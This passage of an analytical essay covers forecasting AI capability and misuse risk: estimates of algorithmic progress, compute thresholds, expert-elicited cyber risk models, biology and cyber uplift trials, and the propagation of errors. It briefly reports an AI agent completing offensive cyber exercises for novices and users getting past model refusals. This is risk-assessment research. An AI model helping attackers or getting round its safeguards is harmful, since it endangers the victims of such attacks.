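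The rest comes mostly from sparse data. MIRI's 60x is a weighted average of rates at different capability levels, which range from 2x to about 30,000x, with a median of 16x. Its author expects 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate depends on how strongly capability responds to compute within three Llama families. The two older families imply 5x and 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

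Different methods all give rapid progress, and Epoch AI's author doubts that this is a coincidence. However, the methods share some inputs. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate their slope partly from Llama 3.1, so anything unusual about how Meta trained that family would affect both results. Like Whitfill and colleagues, MIRI takes its compute estimates from Epoch AI. Early versions of the analysis in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave rates such as 200x because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

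### When good algorithms and large compute go together

Most of these estimates also have a problem that more data wouldn't solve. A researcher can usually find out when a developer released a model and estimate its compute, but can't observe how good its algorithms were compared with those of other models from the same year. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the estimated effect of compute will include the effect of better algorithms.

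Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score. If compute grows tenfold over two years and scores rise by 20 points, better algorithms must have added the other 10. That improvement has the same effect as another tenfold increase in compute over the two years, or 3.2x a year.

Now suppose that, within any one year, developers with ten times the compute also have algorithms worth 5 more points. A researcher who compares them with smaller developers finds a gap of 15 points and attributes it all to compute. That leaves only 5 of the 20 points for algorithmic progress. At 15 points for each factor of ten, those 5 points imply algorithmic progress of 1.5x a year, when the true rate is 3.2x. If the larger developers instead have algorithms worth 5 points less, compute seems to add only 5 points for each factor of ten. The researcher then attributes 15 points to algorithms and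 estimates 32x a year, although the true rate is still 3.2x.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, proves that the bias runs in these directions under mild conditions. He also simulates the bias using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho et al. (2024). With true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of +0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously, since they depend on how much algorithms vary between developers.

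The real correlation could be positive or negative. A well-run company may have both the best engineers and the most data. But a company with better algorithms can win with a smaller model and has less reason to pay for a large one. Whitfill finds a hint of the second pattern. On the scale he uses, the effect of more data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 0.04. As a first approximation, this would mean they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, which would turn 2.8x a year into roughly 1.1x. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill accepts that there could be many other reasons.

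Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher chooses both the algorithm and the compute. Model families also avoid it, at least when estimating the effect of compute, which is a good reason to value the Llama and Qwen test even though it has only 30 data points.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability and risk

Regulators need a measure they can apply before anyone has tested a model, and an estimate of compute is available early because developers have to plan for it. The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but it uses compute to identify the models it presumes are most capable. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains that a model that took 10^25 FLOP or more to train falls under the Act's rules on systemic risk. Its developer must assess risks, test the model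 for dangerous capabilities, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left these duties in place, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a different level of capability each year. The Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed to match it drops 3x a year, an equally capable model falls below the threshold after about 15 months. At MIRI's rates, which are the relevant ones here because they describe catching up, this takes four to six months. The presumption would then no longer cover such a model, although it could do just as much harm.

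Ranking models by training compute can also give the wrong order at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times more compute than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if that trend had continued.

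Epoch AI's explanation is that new post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training methods gives the same performance as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the old methods. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but that would have required experiments it didn't have time for while competitors were catching up.

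This doesn't mean that pre-training had stopped working, only that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models to predict how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4 with ten times the pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

The slowdown model's predictions depend on which compute a forecaster counts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as the final training run for its flagship model, GPT-5, shrank. Whitfill and colleagues' equation uses total compute, so the smaller run doesn't contradict it, but it does violate their assumption that training and experiments keep constant shares of the total. A forecaster who put only training compute into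 the same equation would have predicted a fall in capability.

Records of the largest training runs can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI notes that the compute of the largest models was growing 5x a year, but most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. "Training compute" also has no settled definition. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one.

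## Modelling how misuse depends on capability

With a compute threshold, a regulator can decide which models to examine but can't estimate how much harm people will do with them. That also depends on how many people want to cause harm, whether they can get the system to help them, and how well their targets defend themselves. The usual approach is to split harm into four factors and multiply them:

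expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm rises to $30 million. But if only half the groups can get the AI to help them, it rises to $25 million.

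| Factor | How capability could change it | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | people who lacked the skill can now try | motive, access to the system, fear of arrest |
| Attempts per actor | automation makes each attempt cheaper | money, infrastructure, policing |
| Chance of success | better advice, or an agent that does the work | defences, the developer's safeguards |
| Harm per success | attackers can take on more valuable targets | how fast victims recover, the law on ransoms |

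A forecaster who changes only the middle column is assuming that defenders, police and developers don't respond as AI improves.

The formula can also give the wrong total when its inputs are averages. Suppose half of 100 groups make 2 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and the other half make 18 attempts, each with a 3% chance. The average group makes 10 attempts and the average chance is 2%, which implies 20 successes a year. The expected number is actually 28, because the groups that make more attempts are also more likely to succeed at each one. Forecasters can avoid this error by modelling different kinds of attacker separately.

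### From a benchmark score to an estimate of harm

There is very little data on how a benchmark score changes any of the four factors, so forecasters ask experts. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for one step of a cyberattack, estimating the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating and deploying malware. They chose five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records the fastest human team's time on each. The times for these five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that it was the hardest an AI system could solve.

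The experts started from a 25% chance for a group without AI. They raised it to 30–35% with the models of the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question. The 25% came from forecasters in another study, so all the experts would share any error in that starting figure.

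SaferAI, the organisation behind this pilot, then extended the method to whole attacks. In the resulting paper, published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues model nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They divide each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. Their baseline figures, for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, come mostly from data a few years old.

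The capability input is the hardest task an AI system can complete on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, used human experts. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. With ten factors and five levels of capability, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, which takes weeks or months. In the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts.

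In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. Phishing had the largest increase. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, but the number of attempts per actor was not the main factor in any scenario.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected harm fell because the simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Part of the fall is an artefact of the experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This removed some of the rare, very harmful outcomes and so lowered the average. Murray and colleagues found the same effect on individual factors in three of the scenarios where harm rose, so some of those increases may be too small.

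Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario with small companies. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower, and their figure for the total increase in harm was sometimes less than a tenth of the human one. That makes the direction of the results more believable than their size. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

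### What the network represents

Murray and colleagues combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. The benchmark score, B, is at the top. Arrows run from it to the steps of the attack and to the numbers of attackers and attempts and the harm per attack. For each step, the experts estimate

P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

Each estimate is the chance of completing step i of the attack, given the benchmark score and success at the previous step. Multiplying the estimates for all steps gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

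The condition on earlier success matters because the steps share causes. Suppose half of all targets have weak defences, and attackers complete each step 80% of the time against those targets and 20% of the time against the rest. Each step then succeeds half the time on average, so treating three steps as independent gives a 12.5% chance of completing all three. The true figure is 26%, because an attacker who has completed one step is probably facing a weakly defended target.

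Conditioning each step only on the previous one, and ignoring those before it, gives 23%. Murray and colleagues argue that their shortcut of conditioning on the previous step loses nothing, since an attack fails if any step fails. They are right if experts take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that all the earlier steps succeeded too. An expert who considers only the previous step will give too low an estimate.

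Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo sampling to turn the estimates into a range for total harm. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. Taking all the values from one expert preserves another dependency, since someone who expects AI to help with one factor may well expect it to help with the others. If one expert thinks AI doubles both the number of attackers and their chance of success, and another thinks it changes neither, the average increase in harm is 2.5x. Picking an expert separately for each factor would give 2.25x.

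The network leaves out several other dependencies:

- Defenders don't respond to the new threat. Murray and colleagues justify this on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster.
- Every attacker has full access to the AI system's capabilities. The researchers leave out an access factor because people could still get round the safeguards of even the leading models.
- A step either succeeds or fails. In reality, a clumsy success early on can alert the victim and make later steps harder.
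- Alternative methods for the same step fail independently. Two methods with a 30% chance each then give a combined chance of 51%, but if the same defence stops both, the real figure is closer to 30%.
- A higher chance of success doesn't attract more attackers, unless an expert happened to allow for this when estimating their number.

The first two assumptions apply to all nine scenarios and probably make the estimates too high. Finding uplift in seven of the scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than finding it in seven separate studies would be.

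### One score behind every factor

The arrows from the benchmark score represent a real causal link, since a more capable system can help with many parts of an attack. But any error in the score also affects every factor that depends on it. Cybench's tasks are on the code-sharing site GitHub, so a developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident. The score would then rise more than the system's skill, and so would the risk model's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the odds of success and the damage.

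The ranges around the results wouldn't show the problem, because they represent the experts' uncertainty about what a given score implies. The network can also take a range of scores as input, but Murray and colleagues fix the score at one value for the main results.

A saturated benchmark causes the opposite problem. Once a system can complete the hardest task, every later system gets the same score, so the estimated risk stops rising even if AI becomes more capable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already completed 55% of Cybench, compared with 12.5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

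Some of the factors have little to do with the benchmarks. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), yet the phishing scenario has the largest increase. That result depends on a language model's judgement of what skill at hacking puzzles implies about writing deceptive emails. The same language model also set the Cybench score that the researchers treated as the state of the art. The researchers ordered BountyBench's tasks by difficulty using mainly language models' rankings, some of which a human expert checked.

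Choosing a different benchmark for each kind of misuse wouldn't completely remove the dependency. In a post for METR (2026), an organiser of the biology trial notes that many benchmark scores seem to be highly correlated across domains. If a forecaster uses a virology test for biological risk and Cybench for cyber risk, the two scores will tend to rise together.

### The biology trial as a direct test

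Researchers can avoid benchmarks by giving people an AI system and measuring what they do with it. The largest public example in biology is a laboratory trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 77 participants used the internet and leading models without safety classifiers, while the other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no technical instruction from staff.

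Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the three core tasks, so the ratio of the two success rates, 0.79, has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.24 to 2.62. On this measure alone, AI could have reduced the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small because novices did much worse than expected. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore found no significant uplift but did not show that there was none.

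Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages they monitored. They designed the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Even an uplift of 1.4 is modest for systems that did so well on benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices often can't spot a wrong answer that a virologist might notice, and they may not know what to ask next. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model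 to examine.

The trial mainly informs one factor in the four-factor formula, the chance of success. It does not estimate how many people would want to do harm. It also leaves out the difficulty of obtaining a laboratory and materials, because the researchers supplied them. A forecaster who had assumed that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task should lower that number for the models of mid-2025, but should not apply the lower number to later models. According to the METR post, developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running.

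### Novices in cyber exercises

Cyber trials became outdated even faster. The research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 people, half of whom had AI tools. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found mostly insignificant uplift across three simulated attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder ones.

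For novices, AI helped most with the first questions of each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues think the AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Outside an exercise, such help might mainly raise the number of people who try. If so, a model that applied all the uplift to the chance of success would overestimate that chance and underestimate the number of attempts.

The RAND trial also shows why access needs its own factor. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up attempts. The biology trial's models ran with their safety classifiers off, so the two trials measured uplift under different conditions. A forecaster who takes an uplift figure from the RAND trial and then reduces it to allow for safeguards would count part of the safeguards' effect twice.

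RAND later gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an AI agent that can carry out the work itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people running it used simple prompts with no real cyber expertise and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The test used models available in April 2026, three months after the trial ended.

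A forecaster who used the trial to estimate uplift in 2026 would have been badly wrong. The participants had used AI as a chatbot, so their results depended partly on their own skill, which mattered much less with an agent. Still, the exercises had no active defenders, and a system that can break into a passive network may fail when someone is monitoring it. Sperisen and colleagues think such exercises may be close to saturation, in which case they will soon have the same problem as a saturated benchmark.

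### Conditional forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's study gives a rare chance to check a conditional forecast. The median expert put the annual epidemic risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists, which o3 soon did. When Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters a nearly identical question several months later, the median was still 0.3%.

This comparison is imperfect because the two surveys had different participants and people disagree widely about the risk. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasts were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. But there is a plausible reason for the missing increase. The original experts were asked to imagine AI matching the top team in early 2026, years before most of them expected it. They may have pictured AI that was far ahead of schedule in every way. The actual system did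 well on one test but, in the trial, gave novices little help.

The trial's result changed forecasts only a little. Of the 65 people who answered the follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also gave forecasts for imaginary trials with newer models. If half of the AI group completed the core tasks, the median forecast was 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if 5% did. So a tenfold rise in success raised the median forecast about fourfold. One explanation is that the question covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and helping novices has little effect on accidents.

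Safeguards can matter as much as capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce a known virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Capability is the same in both cases, so a forecast that leaves out these safeguards could be about three times too high.

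Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reaches similar numbers with an explicit model of attacks by individuals and very small groups. If AI gave substantial help with both laboratory work and planning, the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, before any new safeguards. The probability rises because more people have the necessary skills and because, among those without specialist training, the share who would try doubles. Capability therefore affects motive as well as skill in this model. The model keeps the same values for the share of attackers whom the authorities would stop, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

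Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers, which put the rise at 0.1% to 0.6%. Their figures, the model's own and the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% and 1.5% agree to within a factor of three. But the reviewers were commenting on Righetti's model and its parameters, so their numbers were probably not independent of it. Righetti also co-wrote the full report of the institute's study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), and was a senior author of the biology trial. Few people know this subject, so it makes sense for them to work together, but the overlap means there is less independent evidence than the three sets of figures suggest.

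### Why counts of misuse mislead

With a reliable count of real misuse, forecasters could check their models against events. The counts available come mostly from AI developers and security companies, and they depend on much more than how often people misuse AI:

reported cases = users × share who misuse the system × share detected × share reported

Suppose a developer has 100 million users, one in a million misuses the system, and the developer detects 20% of those cases and publishes them all. It reports 20 cases. A year later it has 200 million users and detects 40% of cases, while the share of users who misuse the system stays the same. It now reports 80. Reported misuse has quadrupled, but actual misuse has doubled, because there are twice as many users.

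A forecast of total harm should include that doubling, since there really are twice as many cases. To find out whether more capable systems lead to more misuse, a forecaster should divide by the number of users and adjust for detection, which requires knowing how many users there were and what share of their activity the developer checked. Without these figures, the trend in reported cases could reflect a change in any of the four terms.

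Detection can also improve at the same time as capability. If a developer uses its newest model to look for misuse, it may find more cases after each release even when nobody's behaviour has changed. The higher count would then look like evidence that capability drives misuse.

Developers also decide what counts as misuse and which cases to publish. A company may publish more cases to look vigilant, or fewer to avoid advertising that criminals use its product. It can only report what happens on its own service. If better safeguards drive people to models they can run on their own computers, the company's count falls even though the misuse continues elsewhere.

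Data on cyberattacks have a similar gap. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers mostly reveal their successes, while victims often keep quiet and can't report attacks they never noticed. This can especially distort estimates of how often attacks succeed. If 40 out of 1,000 attempts succeed, but the public record contains only 20 of the successes and 80 of the failures, the success rate appears to be 20% when it is actually 4%.

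Growth in users also creates a hidden dependency between compute and reported misuse. More users bring a developer more revenue, some of which it spends on compute, and they also produce more reports of misuse. A forecaster who plotted reported misuse against compute would therefore see them rise together, even if greater capability had no effect on anyone's willingness or ability to do harm. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and security analysts build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. The database would be much more useful to forecasters if developers also published their number of users and the share of activity they had checked.

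## Calculating how far an error travels

Most forecasting models multiply their inputs, whether they estimate effective compute or expected harm. If one input is 20% too high, so is the result. When several inputs are wrong, the total error depends on whether the errors have the same cause.

### Turning products into sums

Products are awkward to work with, so forecasters take logarithms, which turn them into sums:

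log(C × A) = log C + log A

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* multiplies spending on training by the computing that a dollar buys, then adjusts for algorithmic progress. Taking logarithms turns this calculation into a sum of three numbers. In base 10, a factor of ten adds 1, a tripling adds 0.48 and a doubling adds 0.30.

The standard measure of how uncertain a number is, its variance, is the average squared error. Its square root, the standard deviation (σ), is the typical size of an error. For a sum of two uncertain numbers,

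Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)

The last term is the covariance, which equals ρ × σ(X) × σ(Y), where ρ is the error correlation. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the term disappears. If one mistake causes both errors, ρ is close to 1 and the term is close to its maximum.

A forecaster's estimate of compute growth might typically be off by 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, and their estimate of algorithmic progress by 0.15. These are ordinary errors. If the forecaster estimates 3.6x a year for compute, the true rate could be 2.9x or 4.5x, and if they estimate 3x a year for algorithms, it could be 2.1x or 4.2x. If the two errors are independent, the error in effective compute is √(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.72 after four years. If they are fully shared, the error is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 a year, or 1.0 after four years.

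| Error correlation | Error after four years, orders of magnitude | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.53 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 |

So the same two estimates can make effective compute wrong by a factor of five or ten. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a fivefold error shifts a milestone's forecast date by about eight months, and a tenfold error shifts it by about a year.

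The calculation also assumes that errors are linked across years. It multiplies the yearly error by four because a forecaster who has the growth rate wrong has it wrong every year. If the yearly errors were independent, some would cancel and the total after four years would be 0.36, half as much. After ten years, the total would be 1.8 with linked errors and 0.57 with independent ones.

With more than two inputs, the formula has a covariance term for every pair. Four inputs make 6 pairs and ten make 45, so even weak correlations can noticeably increase the total error. For ten equally uncertain inputs, a correlation of 0.2 between each pair makes the total error about 1.7 times as large as it would be if the inputs were independent.

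### Four factors that are all too high

The same arithmetic applies to the four factors in a misuse forecast: actors, attempts, chance of success and harm per success. A benchmark score inflated by training on the test tasks could raise the estimates of all four. If each is 20% too high, the harm estimate is 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07 times the true figure.

If the four factors have separate errors of about 1.2 times each, some will be too high and others too low. When the factors are multiplied, their logarithms add, and the typical error in a sum of four independent terms is √4 = 2 times the error in one. The estimate is therefore typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.2² = 1.44. For a true harm of $20 million a year, the shared error gives an estimate of $41 million, while the independent errors typically give between $14 million and $29 million.

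The gap between the effects of shared and independent errors widens as a forecaster splits an attack into more steps. With ten factors, a shared error of 20% in each makes the estimate 6.2 times too high, while independent errors of the same size typically move it by a factor of 1.8. A detailed model can be easier to check than a simple one, but if all its numbers come from one panel or one benchmark, a shared error affects more factors.

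### Simulating with common draws

Most real models are too complex for the formula alone, so forecasters use Monte Carlo sampling, as Murray and colleagues did. This means running the model several thousand times with randomly drawn inputs. The spread of results shows how uncertain the forecast is, provided that the draws reflect the dependencies between inputs.

When two forecasts use the same input, the computer should draw its value once per run and use it in both, which is called a common draw. With separate draws, a single run could have compute growing 5x a year in the capability forecast and 2x a year in the misuse forecast, which can't both be true.

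In the four-factor example, suppose the error in each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a typical size of 20%.

| | One common draw | Four separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm, relative to the central estimate | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Chance of more than double the central estimate | 17% | 3% |
| Chance of more than triple the central estimate | 7% | 0.1% |

Both columns have the same median, so a forecaster who reports only the median would miss the difference between them. That difference is mainly in the worst outcomes, which are usually why people forecast misuse.

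Forecasters often introduce separate draws when they use another forecaster's published results. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* simulated 10,000 possible paths for training compute. Each path combined uncertain growth rates with an uncertain date at which fast growth would end. A path on which growth ends early has low compute in every later year. Someone who draws each year's compute separately from the published ranges loses that connection and gets paths that are low in 2030 and high in 2031 for no reason. It is safer to use whole paths, so that run 3,017 of the compute forecast feeds run 3,017 of the capability forecast, which feeds run 3,017 of the misuse forecast.

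Common draws can also reduce uncertainty. To find the effect of a safeguard, a forecaster compares harm with and without it, and any error that affects both estimates equally drops out of the comparison. In the formula, the covariance term changes sign:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

If estimates of harm with and without a safeguard are each typically off by a factor of 2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the ratio between them is typically off by a factor of only 1.4. If the errors were drawn independently, the ratio would seem to be off by a factor of 2.7, and a useful safeguard could look no better than chance. The relative effect of a safeguard can therefore be much more certain than the amount of harm.

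A simulation can only sample errors its author thought of. Before March 2026, a forecaster could have sampled time horizons from METR's published ranges in every run and still missed the mistake in METR's code, because all the ranges were centred on figures affected by that mistake.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Sometimes a forecaster has a probability for each of two events but no idea how closely they are linked. The chance that both happen still has limits, known as Fréchet bounds after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

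max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Suppose there is a 70% chance that someone trains a model on more than 10^28 FLOP by some date, and a 60% chance that a model reaches a one-month time horizon by then. The chance of both can't exceed the chance of the less likely one, so it is at most 60%. It is also at least 30%, because the two probabilities add up to 130%. Multiplying them, which assumes the events are independent, gives 42%.

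Often the forecaster knows at least the direction of the link. More compute presumably doesn't make a long time horizon less likely. The chance of both then can't be lower than it would be if the two were independent, so the range narrows to 42–60%.

Assuming independence can be a much bigger mistake for rare events. If a major cyberattack has a 10% chance and a failure of the backup systems has a 5% chance, multiplying them gives a 0.5% chance of both. The upper bound is 5%, ten times as high, and the true figure could be close to it if the attack causes the backups to fail.

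The chance that at least one of two events happens also has bounds. It is at least the larger of their probabilities and at most their sum (or 100%, if the sum is more). If two disasters each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is between 5% and 10%. A strong positive link lowers the figure here, because the disasters tend to happen together. Ignoring a dependency can therefore make a forecast too alarming or too reassuring, depending on the question.

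The bounds become very wide for long chains. If an attack has four steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance of completing all of them is anywhere from 20% to 80%. That range is of little use as a forecast, but it shows that the single figure of 41% depends on assuming the steps are independent.

Fréchet bounds are also valid only if the separate probabilities are correct. If the 70% and the 60% both rest on the same overestimate of compute growth and should have been 50% and 40%, the correct range is 0–40%. The chance of both could then be below the original lower bound of 30%.

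### Errors that cancel and then reappear

A negative correlation can hide an error completely when a forecaster estimates one input by subtracting another from a known total. For example, nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so forecasters commonly measure how fast capability has grown, express it as growth in effective compute, and subtract the growth in physical compute. They count the remainder as algorithmic progress.

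Suppose that effective compute grew by 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, half from physical compute and half from algorithms. A forecaster overestimates the growth in physical compute at 0.6, and so puts algorithmic progress at 0.4. If the forecaster extends both trends, the errors cancel and the forecast total of 1.0 is exactly right.

The error returns as soon as compute departs from its trend. The table shows how long it takes to gain five orders of magnitude, assuming that algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of compute.

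| Future compute growth | True growth in effective compute | Forecast growth | True years | Forecast years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend continues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Half the past trend | 0.75 | 0.70 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 a year, from an outside projection | 0.70 | 0.60 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

The forecast could match the data for years without revealing the problem. It would then start to err when money, chips or electricity run short, which is when a policymaker might want it. Using an outside projection brings back the whole error, while halving the past trend brings back only half of it, because the forecaster is halving an inflated number.

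If algorithmic progress instead depends on compute, so that halving compute growth also halves algorithmic progress, the forecast adds 0.3 and 0.2 where the true values are 0.25 and 0.25, and the errors still cancel. Whitfill and colleagues' rule works this way, because it scales horizon growth with compute growth, but it takes future compute from OpenAI's projections. If past compute growth were overstated as above and the projections were right, the forecast time horizon would grow a sixth too slowly in every future year. If the same mistake in converting dollars to FLOP inflated both the past and the projected figures, the errors would cancel again.

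Leaving algorithms out is an extreme version of the problem. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* relates the length of tasks that models can complete to their training compute. Using only four GPT models gives 3.2x instead of 5x. As a commenter notes, the method doesn't separate the benefit of compute from that of better algorithms. The 5x figure would work well enough while compute and algorithms keep improving together, but it can't be used to predict what happens if one of them slows. Whitfill and colleagues' figure with algorithms held fixed was only about 2.8x.

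If one input was estimated by subtracting another from a known total, a simulation needs to draw the two together, so that when one goes up the other goes down by the same amount. If it drew them separately, with a typical error of 0.1 in each, total growth on the past trend would look uncertain by 0.14 a year, even though it is known.

### Bio Anchors

Errors in real forecasts sometimes add up instead of cancelling. In the best-known model of AI timelines from the early 2020s, the errors skewed the result in the same direction, and the largest came from an input that its author had barely studied.

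Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. The method, usually called Bio Anchors, treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress (Epoch AI, *Grokking bioanchors*). It first estimates how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and then when developers could afford that much.

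Cotra based the first estimate on six comparisons with biology. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and another was all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to three anchors that assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain, using the equation

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, which Cotra put at about 10^16 FLOP. H, the "horizon", is the amount of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback, which could range from a second to several years. (METR uses "horizon" to mean something else.) KP^α is the number of rounds of feedback that training takes, which rises with the number of parameters, P. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The median requirement ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on its value.

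The second estimate needed forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," in a passage Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study of image classification by Hernandez and Brown. They took six models released from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra also had a colleague's summary of an older study of six other fields, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

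She then slowed the rate further, to a halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Researchers had been able to work directly on those narrow benchmarks, but nobody could yet test an algorithm on transformative AI, which might also need progress on several separate problems. Alexander summarises her rate as a 1.3x improvement a year, compared with today's usual 3x.

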